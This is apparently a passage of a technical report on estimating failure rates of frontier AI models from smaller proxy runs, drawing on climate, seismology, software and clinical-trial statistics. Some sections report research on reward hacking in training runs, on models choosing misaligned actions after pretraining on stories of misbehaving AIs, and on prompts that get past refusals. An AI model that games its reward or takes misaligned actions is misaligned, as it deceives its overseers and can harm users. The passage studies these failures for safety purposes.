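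The details of the small runs can also reverse a ranking. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, compared a public dataset called DCLM with a version that removed duplicates more strictly. In a model with 125 million parameters, DCLM was better at one common learning rate and worse at a slightly higher one. A single training step suggests why. If η is the learning rate, g the gradient of the training loss, and v and H the gradient and curvature of the loss on the test data, the step changes the test loss by approximately

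−η v·g + (η²/2) gᵀHg.

At a very low learning rate the first term dominates, which measures how well the training data points the model in the right direction. At higher rates the second term can outweigh it and reverse the ranking of two datasets. The coefficient for data therefore depends on the learning rate, and developers of large models usually tune the learning rate to the data they have chosen.

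Wang and colleagues suggest training the small models at a learning rate at least 30 times lower than usual. Across 23 recipes, the small models' losses then had a rank correlation above 0.95 with those of fully tuned 1-billion-parameter models. This is impressive for average loss, but the method may be less useful for behaviour that appears only in well-trained models, because a model trained this way learns much less.

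Small-model rankings are also more reliable on some benchmarks than on others. Heineman and colleagues defined a benchmark's signal as the gap between the best and worst models, and its noise as the fluctuation between the last checkpoints of a run, both relative to the average score. The ratio of signal to noise predicted how often a small-model ranking would hold at 1 billion parameters, with an R² of 0.63 across benchmarks. This was much better than signal or noise alone, neither of which predicted it well.

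A developer could calculate this ratio for a safety test before relying on small models. If the small models all fail almost never or almost always, the test has little signal and the ranking will be mostly noise. Replacing right-or-wrong scores with probabilities can help. When Magnusson and colleagues did this for two programming benchmarks, the share of pairs the small models got right rose from barely above chance to about 80%. Two mathematics benchmarks showed no such gain.

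All of these studies predict average results or rankings, but they don't estimate how much a new large run could differ from its predicted result. Khaddaj and colleagues trained one model per dataset and size, so they could not separate the effect of the data from chance differences between runs. Magnusson and colleagues trained three seeds per recipe at 1 billion parameters and found standard deviations of up to 2 percentage points for some recipes on most tasks. If one recipe is better by 1 point on average and each run has a standard deviation of 2 points, a single run of the better recipe will score lower than a single run of the other about 36% of the time.

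### Predicting when reward hacking takes over

SimHack, the simulator of reward hacking, goes further by predicting a distribution of outcomes for each recipe. Deng and colleagues ran it 100 times per recipe, sampling the model's answers at random each time, and got a spread of dates at which hacking takes over.

The simulator's predictions put eight recipes for the larger model in nearly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.85, compared with 0.67 for predictions from five real runs of each recipe. The simulator's average error in the median date was 11%, but this includes one recipe that both methods predicted without error. Excluding that recipe, the average was 13%.

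Deng and colleagues also used the simulator to choose between orders of training problems. In real runs, the four orders they selected delayed hacking by 97% on average compared with four ordinary orders. Putting easy problems first, a common practice, tended to make hacking start earlier. So did sampling more answers per problem, presumably because the hack is then more likely to appear early in a run.

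The simulator's advantage nearly disappears for runs in which hacking starts unusually early, which are the runs a cautious developer cares about most. When predicting the date by which a fifth of runs have started hacking, the simulator had an average loss of 0.079, against 0.083 for five real runs (lower is better). It did better on four recipes and worse on three. The ten real runs per recipe are also too few to check the extreme tail. SimHack is therefore good evidence that developers can adjust for recipe when choosing between options, but weaker evidence that they can predict how bad an unlucky run will be.

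### When seeds agree but the recipe still matters

A seed sweep holds the recipe fixed, so it gives no information about β. Alignment researchers have debated a related question, path dependence, which is how sensitive a trained model's behaviour is to the details of its training. Suppose that all but one in 10¹⁵ random seeds lead to the same kind of model. No feasible sweep would find the exception, but a developer might easily reach it by deliberately changing the training. Selecting one outcome in 10¹⁵ takes only about 50 bits of information, and a brief change to the training objective can supply that much. For example, a small network trained for 100 steps with a penalty on large weights can settle on an unusual solution and keep it for thousands of steps after the penalty ends.

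Others reply that this shouldn't count as path dependence, since the path makes no difference across the runs that the recipe produces. The dispute is mostly about what "path dependence" means. If τ_seed is 0.1, a run at the 95th percentile has only 1.2 times the median rate of a rare failure. But a recipe change with an effect of 2 on the log-odds scale would still multiply that rate by more than seven, and no one could have predicted this from the sweep.

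*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) tested how text about AI affects a model's choices by comparing four 6.9-billion-parameter models trained on different amounts and kinds of this text. For two of the models, about 1% of the training data consisted of synthetic documents about AIs that either misbehave or behave well in high-stakes situations. The models then chose between an aligned and a misaligned action in thousands of scenarios. The table gives the share of misaligned choices before post-training.

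| Pretraining text | Questions used to write the documents | Held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| With misbehaving AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| With most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| With well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

The increase from 45% to 51% fits the worry that stories about dangerous AI make models more dangerous, but it is the weakest result in the table. Tice and colleagues trained each model once, using about 20,000 GPU-hours, and their error bars cover only the wording of the prompts. The increase is 0.24 in log-odds, which is within the usual threshold of 2.8 × τ_seed for a difference between two single runs if τ_seed is 0.09 or more. Some benchmarks varied that much across the ten runs by Madaan and colleagues. The increase is also absent on the held-out questions, and after post-training, the model trained on text about misbehaving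 AIs chose the misaligned action less often than the model trained on ordinary text.

The fall to 9% is much harder to attribute to chance. It is a change of 2.1 in log-odds, which would be ordinary random variation only if τ_seed were about 0.76. The fall also appears on questions that weren't used to write the documents. When a prompt asked the model to be helpful, harmless and honest, the gap remained after post-training, at 9% against 34%.

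An even smaller change had a similar effect. Tice and colleagues trained another model on 1 billion extra tokens at the end of its base training, half of them from the documents about well-behaved AIs. Those documents made up less than 0.1% of its training data up to that point. After post-training, it chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the model trained on such documents throughout. A public description of a frontier recipe could easily omit a difference this small, and outside analysts would then be unable to adjust for it.

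The effect doesn't carry over neatly to other models. In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported a test of the same documents on a model about the size of o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. Researchers trained one copy on the documents about well-behaved AIs, one on the documents about misbehaving AIs and one on neither. All three then went through reasoning training without any safety training.

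On the questions from Tice and colleagues, the copies ranked in the expected order, but the gaps were smaller. On most tests of ordinary chat, both kinds of document gave similar results, at least as good as those without any documents. When the models worked as agents, their average scores did not differ significantly. OpenAI changed the model, the amount of text and the later training at once, so the comparison can't show which of these weakened the effect. The weaker effect does show that an analyst shouldn't apply a β measured on one model and one set of questions unchanged to another.

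### Frontier models as the sample

Researchers can also fit the regression to existing large models instead of running small experiments. In 2024 Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto proposed observational scaling laws, which fit trends to about a hundred public models. Their method assumes that model families differ mainly in how efficiently they turn compute into a few general capabilities.

Epoch AI, a research group, fits a simpler trend to models at the frontier. Its Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score, and the trend covers the 13 models that each held the record when they came out between September 2024 and June 2026. The record rose by 14 points a year. Epoch calculates a 90% prediction interval for the next model's score, which accounts for uncertainty in the index scores and the slope, and for how far models scatter around the line.

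*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) gives the release date as November 9, 2026. The trend value for that date is about 168, with an interval from 164 to 174. Epoch's newsletter two days after the release reported a score of 174 for Fable 5.2, which is at the top of the interval and about five months ahead of the trend line. None of the 13 earlier models was more than 1.7 points above the line.

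Whether this is surprising depends on whether the residuals are exchangeable, and there are reasons to doubt that they are. Ten of the 13 models came from OpenAI. Two of those, o3-pro and GPT-5 Pro, are versions of o3 and GPT-5 that think for longer, so the list contains fewer than 13 separate training runs. The list also includes only models that beat all earlier ones, which excludes disappointing runs. Finally, the line had to extend five months past its last data point.

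Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, names Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as the two models at the top of the index. When two labs move ahead of the trend in the same month, the most likely explanation is something they share, such as better chips or similar training methods. Their residuals then count as fewer than two independent observations.

The index also contains an example of a missing predictor, reasoning training. Epoch's separate trend line for models without reasoning training rises by only 6 points a year. It predicts a score of about 134, with an upper limit of 139, for a model released in mid-December 2024. OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model released then, scored 143. An analyst who had only the older models could not have estimated the effect of reasoning training, because none of them had received it.

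A high residual on this index is weak evidence about a model's safety. It isn't even enough to establish how useful the model is, since Hong found that none of six models, including the top two, met Epoch's standard for employees on real tasks from Epoch's own work. It also doesn't show whether failure rates rise or fall. In Anthropic's cybersecurity exercise, the rate of severely harmful actions jumped with Mythos 5 and then fell back in the three models that followed.

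The residual suggests that Fable 5.2 is further from its predecessors than its release date alone would imply. An analyst who uses capability to predict failure should therefore place it further along the x axis and give it a wider prediction interval. Anthropic reasoned similarly when it gave less weight to the record of earlier models after the jump in capability to Mythos Preview.

A proper regression for safety would need results for many models from several labs, all tested in the same way under the same conditions. The analyst would also have to decide what counts as one unit. Anthropic describes Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 as the same underlying model, with stronger safeguards against misuse in Fable. The two products could have very different failure rates on a cybersecurity test, but because they come from one training run, they would add only one residual to the estimate of τᵤ.

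## How have other fields judged one-off systems from a collection of similar ones?

Climate scientists, earthquake engineers and software engineers have each tried to judge a single system from records of similar ones. Their systems were, respectively, the Earth, the site of a power station and one version of a reactor's protection software. They faced the same difficulty as anyone who pools training runs. Some of the variation in the records may not apply to the system being judged, and the records may not reflect all of the uncertainty about that system.

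### Climate simulators and the real climate

A climate simulator is a program that calculates how the atmosphere, oceans and ice would change under given emissions. Research centres build their own, and the results differ. *On constraining projections of future climate using observations and simulations* (Sansom, Stephenson and Bracegirdle, 2017) combined 13 simulators to project Arctic winter temperatures at the end of this century. For each period in the study, the centres had run each simulator between one and nine times, from slightly different starting conditions.

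The repeated starts correspond to seeds and the simulators to recipes. For run r of simulator m, the statistical model is

Xₘᵣ ~ Normal(Xₘ, σₘ²)

Xₘ ~ Normal(μ, σ²).

Here σₘ is the spread between repeats of one simulator, and σ is the spread between simulators. Each simulator has its own σₘ, and these values also share a common distribution. Two of the 13 simulators had only one run per period, which gives no information about their σₘ, so the analysis has to estimate it from the other eleven. An analyst could likewise estimate τ_seed for a frontier recipe with a single run from recipes with several, if they judged the recipes' values of τ_seed to be exchangeable.

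This model covers only the simulators, and scientists have disagreed about how to connect them to the real climate. The "truth plus error" approach treats each simulator's output as the real climate plus its own error. Under this assumption, the errors average out, so adding enough simulators can make the projection arbitrarily precise. Another approach treats the real climate as exchangeable with the simulators, as if the Earth were one more of them. Sansom and colleagues find neither satisfactory, the first because simulators can share errors and the second because the Earth is a physical system, not a simulator.

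Rougier, Goldstein and House (2013), in *Second-Order Exchangeability Analysis for Multimodel Ensembles*, proposed an alternative. They treat the simulators as exchangeable with one another and the real climate as "coexchangeable" with them. This means that the real climate has the same covariance with every simulator, as Astfalck, Williamson and colleagues (2023) explain in *Coexchangeable process modelling for uncertainty quantification in joint climate reconstruction*. It is equally related to each simulator but isn't one of them. In the simplest version, from a 2010 talk by Rougier and colleagues, *A new statistical framework for analysing multi-model ensembles*, simulator j gives Xⱼ and the real climate is Y, where

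Xⱼ = M + Rⱼ

Y = M + U.

M is what the simulators have in common, Rⱼ is simulator j's own deviation from it, and U is the discrepancy between M and reality. The deviations and the discrepancy have mean zero and are uncorrelated with M and with each other. The simulators and the real climate therefore have the same expected value, and the covariance between any two simulators, or between a simulator and the real climate, is Var(M). If X̄ is the average of m simulators, its error has mean zero and variance

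Var(Y − X̄) = Var(U) + Var(R)/m.

Adding simulators shrinks only the last term. The two older approaches are special cases. The truth-plus-error approach sets U to zero, and full exchangeability gives U the same variance as R. The table shows the standard deviation of the error if simulators typically deviate from M by 1 °C.

| Assumption about the real climate | Standard deviation of U | Error with 13 simulators | Error with 100 simulators |
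|---|---|---|---|
| Truth plus error | 0 °C | 0.28 °C | 0.10 °C |
| Closer to M than most simulators | 0.5 °C | 0.57 °C | 0.51 °C |
| Exchangeable with the simulators | 1 °C | 1.04 °C | 1.00 °C |
| Further from M than most simulators | 1.5 °C | 1.53 °C | 1.50 °C |

The simulators' outputs can't show which row is right because they don't contain U. In their application to winter temperatures from 1980 to 1999, Rougier and colleagues set the variance of U by judging the quality of the simulators, then checked the resulting predictions against recorded temperatures.

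They work only with means and variances, because people often lack well-founded judgements about the finer details of a distribution. This way, they need not assume a normal curve. But means and variances only loosely constrain the probability of an extreme outcome, which is often what matters most for rare failures.

The main objection to treating simulators as exchangeable is that they are not built separately. Sansom and colleagues point out that some centres maintain several simulators and that different centres often share components, so a cluster of related simulators can dominate the result. Agreement between simulators is then weaker evidence than it looks. One remedy is to claim exchangeability only for a chosen subset, as Astfalck and colleagues did by using one simulation per modelling group. Selection can't remove errors caused by limits in knowledge and computing power that all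 the groups share, so the discrepancy term has to cover those. For frontier models, the same remedy would leave only a handful of runs, one per lab.

Sansom and colleagues also adjusted for a known difference between simulators, much as one might adjust training runs for size. In the Arctic, a simulator's present temperature helps predict its future warming, because it reflects how much sea ice the simulator has to melt. Combining this relationship with real observations lowered the projected warming by more than 2 °C in some regions and cut the uncertainty by up to 30%. They call such a relationship a constraint on the real climate only if there is a physical reason to expect it there too. The same caution applies to a trend across small training runs, since it may reflect something that small models share and a frontier model lacks.

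They also show that ignoring the spread between repeated starts can bias the projection. Random noise in a predictor flattens the fitted slope. If the noise has a quarter of the variance of the true differences between simulators, the slope is 20% too small. Predicting a large model's failure rate from the score of a single small run has the same problem, because part of that score is due to the seed.

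The discrepancy is harder to check for training runs than for climate simulators. Climate scientists can compare simulators with decades of measurements of the Earth, but a planned frontier run has not produced any data. A discrepancy term for the gap between proxy runs and a frontier run would have to come mostly from judgement and from gaps between earlier runs. Climate simulators are also all built to reproduce the Earth's climate, whereas developers rarely design a small run to reproduce the failures of a larger one.

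### Earthquake records from other sites

An engineer designing a power station needs to know how strongly the ground there could shake, but the site may have few or no records of strong earthquakes. Seismologists therefore fit an equation to records from many sites. In simplified form, the shaking Y in one earthquake at one site is

ln Y = f(magnitude, distance) + B + S + W.

B is how much stronger or weaker this earthquake was than predicted at all sites. S is how much this site differs from the prediction in every earthquake, for example because of its soil. W is everything else. The traditional method combines the spread of all three into one standard deviation and uses it to predict future shaking at a single site.

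In seismic hazard analysis, the ergodic assumption is that shaking varies across places in the same way as it varies over time at one place. Anderson and Brune (1999), in *Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis without the Ergodic Assumption*, objected that the standard deviation of shaking is estimated mainly from many stations recording a few earthquakes, so it mostly measures differences between places. Those differences stay the same from one earthquake to the next, as when a site's soil amplifies shaking every time.

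Anderson and Brune imagined a single fault that repeatedly produces the same earthquake, with identical shaking at the site each time. Their later summary, *Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis*, gives figures for a magnitude 8 earthquake 15 km away. The predicted peak acceleration is 0.36 g (g is the acceleration due to gravity), with a standard deviation of 0.43 on the logarithmic scale. These figures imply a 0.9% chance that one earthquake exceeds 1 g. The chance that at least one of a hundred earthquakes exceeds 1 g would be 58% if each were an independent draw, but it stays at 0.9% if they are all identical, because either all of them exceed 1 g or none do.

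Precariously balanced rocks near the San Andreas fault in California provided some physical evidence. At a site about 15 km from the fault, Brune estimated that an acceleration of roughly 0.3 to 0.5 g would topple one. Such rocks have stood for around 10,000 years, through many large earthquakes. Yet hazard maps gave accelerations of 1.2 to 1.6 g near faults for a return period of about 2,500 years. Anderson and Brune thought the mapmakers had mistaken differences between sites for variation over time. They also listed other possible explanations, including that the accelerations needed to topple the rocks were poorly estimated and that earthquakes on that fault are weaker than the equations predict.

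Later studies estimated S directly by comparing several earthquakes recorded at the same station. *Application of Single-Station Sigma Ground Motion Prediction Equations in Practice*, by Abrahamson and Hollenback, lists four of them. In those studies, removing the differences between sites reduced the standard deviation by 9% to 16%, from 0.68–0.80 to 0.62–0.67, so site differences accounted for 17% to 29% of the variance.

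The single-station figures confirm the direction of Anderson and Brune's objection but not its size. They suggested that, for large earthquakes, the part that really varies over time has a standard deviation below 0.15. The single-station figures are more than four times that, although they still include repeatable effects of the path between fault and site.

Even a modest reduction in the standard deviation makes extreme shaking much less likely. In the study with the largest reduction, it fell from 0.799 to 0.672. If the distribution is normal, that lowers the chance of shaking more than ten times the median from about 1 in 500 to 1 in 3,300.

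S for a given site is uncertain, so an engineer can't use the smaller number on its own. Abrahamson and Hollenback estimated S for the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California from two earthquakes recorded there. The site shook about 70% more than predicted at low frequencies and about 20% less at high ones. Adding this information raised the estimated hazard at low frequencies and lowered it at high ones. For a site with no records, the uncertainty about S is as large as the spread between sites, and the average hazard doesn't change.

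Using the spread across all labs' models to predict the next model from a lab with a long record would repeat the ergodic mistake. The predicted spread would be too large because it would include differences between labs, while the next model comes from a known lab. Repeated fine-tuning understates the spread between complete runs, and neither overstating nor understating the spread is always the more cautious error.

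For a single event, though, the probability doesn't depend on how much of the uncertainty is repeatable. Both versions of the thought experiment give a 0.9% chance for the next earthquake, and their predictions differ only over many earthquakes. A developer about to do one run needs to know the total uncertainty, while a regulator considering a hundred runs also needs to know how much of it they share, because a shared flaw could make nearly all of them bad at once.

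A lab is also less stable than a site like Diablo Canyon, where the soil doesn't change in response to the last earthquake. Developers change their training in response to the last model, so even a long record from one lab describes a process that may no longer exist.

### Programs written to one specification

Some makers of safety-critical software have separate teams write the same program, so that if one version fails, another may work. Airbus did this for the A320 family, while Boeing decided against it for the 777. *A theoretical basis for the analysis of multiversion software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) treats each version as a random selection from all the possible programs for a specification, in order to work out how often two versions would fail together. The specification and the way of working correspond to a training recipe, and each program to a training run.

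Let θ(x) be the probability that a randomly selected program fails on input x. This measures how difficult the input is, and it corresponds to the share of runs that misclassify an image in Jordan's experiments. If two teams work independently, both versions fail on x with probability θ(x)². In use, though, the input X is random, so

P(one given version fails) = E[θ(X)]

P(both fail) = E[θ(X)²] = (E[θ(X)])² + Var(θ(X)).

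If two versions failed independently, the probability of both failing would be the square of the average failure probability. Unless every input is equally difficult, the actual probability is higher by the variance in failure probability across inputs. When one version fails, the input is probably a difficult one, so the other version is more likely to fail too.

Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, illustrate this with five possible inputs.

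| Input | Share of use | Probability that a random program fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 0% |
| 2 | 0.1% | 10% |
| 3 | 0.4% | 60% |
| 4 | 0.45% | 70% |
| 5 | 0.05% | 30% |

A randomly chosen program fails 0.58% of the time. If failures were independent, two programs would both fail 0.0034% of the time, but they actually both fail 0.37% of the time, about 110 times as often. When one program fails on an input, the other has a 64% chance of failing on it too.

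Littlewood and Miller extended the theory in 1989 to teams that must use different methods, such as different programming languages. Each method then has its own difficulty function, and

P(both fail) = E[θ_A(X)] × E[θ_B(X)] + Cov(θ_A(X), θ_B(X)).

The covariance between the two methods' failure rates can be negative, so two versions could in principle do better than independence. Having different weak points is not enough to make it negative. Suppose two rare kinds of input each make up 1% of use, and all other inputs are easy for both methods. Programs written by method A fail on half of the first kind and a tenth of the second, and programs written by method B do the reverse. Two programs written by the same method then both fail on 0.26% of inputs, while one program from each method both fail on 0.10%. The mixed pair is better, but independence would give 0.0036%. The covariance is still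 positive because both methods find the same 98% of inputs easy.

In 1986 Knight and Leveson tested whether programs fail independently by running 27 of them on a million random inputs. Simultaneous failures were much more common than they would have been if failures were independent. Groups of three programs that decided by majority vote still failed far less often on average than single programs, though some groups failed more often than some single programs.

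In *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity in a Large Population of Programs*, van der Meulen and Revilla (2008) ran a much larger test on programs that people around the world had submitted to an online programming contest. They analysed 36,123 programs written to one specification, then 89,402 programs covering 60 specifications. According to van der Meulen's thesis, *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity* (2008), the comparison used one program per author, since later attempts tended to repeat the same faults, and gradually removed the least reliable programs from the pool.

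When the pool contained many unreliable programs, the two programs in a pair failed almost independently. As the pool improved, their failures became more correlated. Among reliable programs, both programs in a pair failed together about a hundred times less often than a single program failed. If each program fails on one in 10,000 inputs, both would fail together on one in a million, whereas independence would predict one in 100 million. Pairing programs written in different languages (C, C++ or Pascal) added little benefit.

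The programs were short and most of the programmers were probably students, so the factor of a hundred may not apply to industrial software. The growing correlation is easier to generalise because it has a plausible mechanism. For one specification, van der Meulen found that only a few faults dominated the difficulty function and that some were much harder to find than others. Removing programs with the obvious faults leaves those that fail on the difficult inputs. Similarly, if labs screen their models with similar safety tests, the models that pass could all fail in the situations that the tests miss.

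Some prompts are also harder than others for language models. In the refusal study by Chang, Kuo and colleagues, pretraining on new text changed which prompts got past the model's refusals only slightly more than a new run on the same text did. Similarly, a new programming language added little here. Changing the safety examples had a much larger effect. Different methods seem most useful when they change which inputs are difficult.

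The software theory assumes that the teams work independently, which is the assumption that fits frontier models least well. Frontier models share much of their ancestry, so two of them may fail together on a given prompt more often than θ(x)² implies, even before averaging over prompts.

Estimating a failure rate for the whole population of programs is much harder than measuring it for particular ones. In *The Predictive Information Obtained by Testing Multiple Software Versions*, a 1987 report for NASA, Lee and Eckhardt thought it unlikely that anyone could estimate small failure probabilities precisely enough across a population of programmers, so they focused on how precisely they could be estimated for a given set of programs. For Knight and Leveson's 27 programs, the average failure rate was 0.070%, with a standard error of 0.0006% from the limited number of test inputs.

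Lee and Eckhardt suggest a standard deviation of 0.6% for a new set of programmers, nearly nine times the estimate. That looks too high, because it is the standard deviation for a single random input rather than for an average over many. Van der Meulen reports that each of the 27 programs failed on less than 1% of inputs. If that holds for other programmers too, the average failure rate of 27 new programs has a standard deviation of roughly 0.05% at most. This could still be about 80 times the standard error from testing, and more test inputs would not reduce it.

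Engineers have used the population theory mainly to understand why versions fail together and to choose between development methods. To approve a particular program, they test that program itself. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that a program must complete about 4,600 realistic trials without a failure to give 99% confidence that its failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. Showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 with the same confidence takes ten times as many trials. Engineers completed such a test for the protection software of Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor.

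The cautious rule is to treat a program as new after any change, even one meant to fix a fault, and start counting again, because there is no limit to the harm a bad fix can do. Further training is also such a change, and it can alter a model's behaviour far more widely than a typical software fix.

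## How should an estimate change when exchangeability is in doubt?

Software engineers who restart their count after every change avoid relying on outdated evidence, but they learn nothing about a version they have not yet built. A developer who wants to forecast a planned frontier run has to use proxy runs (cheaper runs, usually of smaller models) and allow for the chance that they are misleading. The two main ways to do this are to add a term for the gap between the proxies and the frontier run, and to give some probability to the frontier run having little in common with them.

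### Adding a discrepancy

Let m be the log-odds of failure that the proxy runs predict. The frontier run's true log-odds are then

θ = m + δ + u, with δ ~ Normal(0, ω²) and u ~ Normal(0, c²τ²).

The discrepancy δ is the gap between the prediction and the average of the frontier runs that the recipe could have produced, like the gap between climate simulators and the real climate. The run effect u is this particular run's distance from that average. The spread between proxy runs is τ, and c is the ratio of the frontier spread to the proxy spread. If δ and u are independent and the developer knows m exactly, the forecast has variance ω² + c²τ².

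Suppose the median forecast is one failure in 100,000 prompts and τ = 1. The table gives the 95th percentile of the failure rate as a multiple of that median.

| | ω = 0 | ω = 1 | ω = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| c = 0.5 | 2.3 | 6.3 | 30 |
| c = 1 | 5 | 10 | 40 |
| c = 2 | 27 | 40 | 105 |

All nine forecasts are compatible with the same proxy data. With c = 1, the 95th percentile is about 1 in 19,000 if the proxies are unbiased, 1 in 10,000 if ω = 1 and 1 in 2,500 if ω = 2. Values of c far from 1 are also plausible, since Ajroldi and colleagues could triple the spread in loss between seeds by changing only the learning rate or the batch size.

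A developer can also read the table in reverse and ask how large ω must be to change a decision. If the rule is that the 95th percentile must stay below 1 in 10,000, and c = τ = 1, the run passes only if ω is below 0.98. At ω = 0.98, about two thirds of proxy predictions fall within a factor of 2.7 of the frontier average. People can use past predictions to debate that figure, which is easier than debating whether runs are exchangeable.

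This kind of sensitivity analysis can show that a conclusion depends on an assumption. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) compared two transformer designs by fitting a curve of loss against scale to small models of each. When they let the two curves level off at different losses, the older design appeared to overtake the newer one at sizes beyond those they had tested. When they made both curves level off at the same loss, the newer design stayed ahead. The small runs could not settle which assumption was right, so they relied more on the results near the sizes they had tested, which favoured the newer design.

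The discrepancy need not be centred on zero. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where the direction of the error is known. To see how much a model leaks, privacy researchers often fine-tune it on some text several times instead of pretraining it on that text once. Repetition increases memorisation, so this method tends to overestimate leakage. An analyst who knows this should move the whole forecast down, because only widening it would leave the median too high.

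### What a single frontier run cannot show

As with the climate simulators, adding proxy runs removes only part of the error, because proxy runs contain no information about δ or c. If m is the average of the proxy runs and ω = c = τ = 1, increasing their number from 10 to 1,000 lowers the 95th percentile only from 10.8 to 10.2 times the median.

Testing the finished frontier run helps less than one might expect. Suppose evaluators measure its failure rate precisely and find it 7.4 times as high as predicted, a miss of 2 on the log-odds scale. Perhaps the proxies were misleading, or perhaps this was an unlucky run. The best estimate of δ is

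2 × ω² / (ω² + c²τ²),

so the division depends on the values that the analyst assumed beforehand. It matters if the developer is thinking of training the same recipe again, because a rerun would have the same δ but a new u. The last two columns are multiples of the rate that the proxies originally predicted.

| Assumed beforehand (τ = 1) | Share of the miss due to δ | Central forecast for a rerun | 95th percentile for a rerun |
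|---|---|---|---|
| ω = 0, c = 1 | 0% | 1 | 5 |
| ω = 1, c = 1 | 50% | 2.7 | 20 |
| ω = 2, c = 1 | 80% | 5 | 45 |

A miss this large is some evidence that the total variance is large, but it can't show where the variance comes from. The pairs ω = 2, c = 1 and ω = 1, c = 2 both give a total variance of 5, so the first frontier run's result is equally likely under both. But after the miss, the central forecast for a rerun is 5 times the original prediction under the first pair and 1.5 times under the second. Only a second frontier run of the same recipe could begin to separate them, because δ would cancel out of the difference between the two runs.

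If a developer used proxies to predict several earlier frontier runs and wrote down the predictions before training began, the prediction errors give a direct estimate of ω² + c²τ². A forecast for the next recipe requires only this total. The solution is only partial because the past errors must themselves be exchangeable with the next one, and a handful of them gives a very rough estimate of a variance.

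Engineers who fit simulators to physical experiments have faced this difficulty for decades. In 2001 Kennedy and O'Hagan described measurements of a real system as the sum of the simulator's output, a discrepancy, and measurement error. Li and Xiong (2026), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Experiments and Extrapolation*, explain that without further constraints any value of the simulator's parameters can fit the data perfectly, because the discrepancy can absorb any mismatch. Leaving out the discrepancy doesn't solve the problem, because more data then only increases confidence in the wrong values, as *Considering discrepancy when calibrating a mechanistic electrophysiology model* (2020) points out.

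The usual remedy is to constrain the discrepancy with outside knowledge. Li and Xiong fix its average over chosen parts of the tested range, at zero if nothing better is known. They used their method to predict how mirrors in chip-making machines behave at temperatures far above those in the training data, and it did much better than existing methods. Extrapolation can therefore work, but their simulator represents physical processes that continue to operate at higher temperatures, and nobody has an equally good theory of how failure rates change with model size. The standard method also has trouble when the discrepancy depends on the inputs, according to *Bayesian Model Calibration for Extrapolative Prediction via Gibbs Posteriors* (2019). Model size is one of the inputs, and a gap between small and large models could well grow with it.

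### Letting a run stand alone

A normal distribution for δ treats a moderate gap as much more likely than an enormous one. Someone may instead think the frontier run is probably much like the others but has a small chance of being quite different. Medical statisticians developed a model for this situation for use in basket trials, which test one drug in several groups of patients, typically people with different cancers that share a mutation.

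Neuenschwander, Wandel and colleagues (2015), in *Robust exchangeability designs for early phase clinical trials with multiple strata*, worried that an ordinary hierarchical model pulls extreme groups too far towards the rest. Their exchangeability–nonexchangeability model, or EXNEX, gives each group j two possibilities:

θⱼ ~ Normal(μ, τ²) with probability πⱼ

θⱼ ~ Normal(mⱼ, vⱼ) with probability 1 − πⱼ.

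In the first case the group shares the common distribution. In the second it has its own distribution, with a mean mⱼ and a variance vⱼ, usually large, that the analyst chooses in advance. This second distribution expresses how little the analyst would know about the group without the other groups, whereas a mixture of clean and bad runs describes a particular kind of failure.

Suppose the estimate for a frontier run has a median of 1 in 100,000, with a standard deviation of 1 if the run is exchangeable with the proxies and 3 if it is not. The forecasts before any test of the run itself are as follows.

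| Probability that the run is not exchangeable | Chance of a rate above 1 in 10,000 | Chance of a rate above 1 in 1,000 | 95th percentile, as a multiple of the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1% | 0.0002% | 5 |
| 10% | 3% | 0.6% | 7 |
| 50% | 12% | 3% | 47 |

A 10% chance that the run is not exchangeable with the others barely changes the 95th percentile, but it raises the chance of a rate above 1 in 1,000 about 3,000-fold, to 0.6%. Nearly all of that 0.6% is the 10% chance multiplied by the 6% chance of such a rate in a non-exchangeable run, so better proxy data would hardly change it. The discrepancy model with ω = c = 1 gives a similar chance of exceeding the lower threshold, 5%, but only a 0.06% chance of exceeding 1 in 1,000. For very bad outcomes, the choice between the two models can affect the estimate more than the inputs to either.

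Results from the run change the weight on exchangeability. The analyst multiplies the prior odds of exchangeability by the ratio of the result's probabilities under the two distributions. Starting from 50%, a precisely measured rate equal to the prediction raises the probability of exchangeability to 75%. A rate 7.4 times the prediction lowers it to 34%, and a rate 20 times the prediction lowers it to 5%. The weight stays the same until the run exists, and a short test barely changes it. A thousand prompts without a failure raise the probability from 50% to only 52%, because the run would usually pass whether or not it was exchangeable with the others.

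In *Reproducing Parts of Neuenschwander et al. (2016)*, Wojciekowski (2026) reruns the EXNEX model on a trial of one drug in ten kinds of sarcoma. None of the 13 patients in one group responded, and the estimated response rate is 5%. Neither of the two patients in another group responded, but the estimate is 13%, close to those for most other groups. The EXNEX estimate for a group with almost no data still depends heavily on the other groups.

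### How borrowing goes wrong when groups differ

Statisticians have compared these methods in simulated trials, where they know the true response rates. If a drug worked in other groups, the methods can make it look effective in a group where it doesn't work. Similarly, if other training runs were safe, the methods can make a dangerous run look safe.

Daniells, Mozgunov and colleagues (2023), in *A comparison of Bayesian information borrowing methods in basket trials*, simulated five groups of 13 patients. They set each method to have a 10% false-positive rate when the drug worked in no group, then made the drug work in some groups and measured the rate in the others. With one responsive group, the false-positive rate was 16.9% for the ordinary hierarchical model and 11.8% for EXNEX. With two to four responsive groups, the hierarchical model's rate was between 21.6% and 42.1%. The rate for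 EXNEX reached 16.1% when only one group was unresponsive, the pattern most like a single bad run among good ones.

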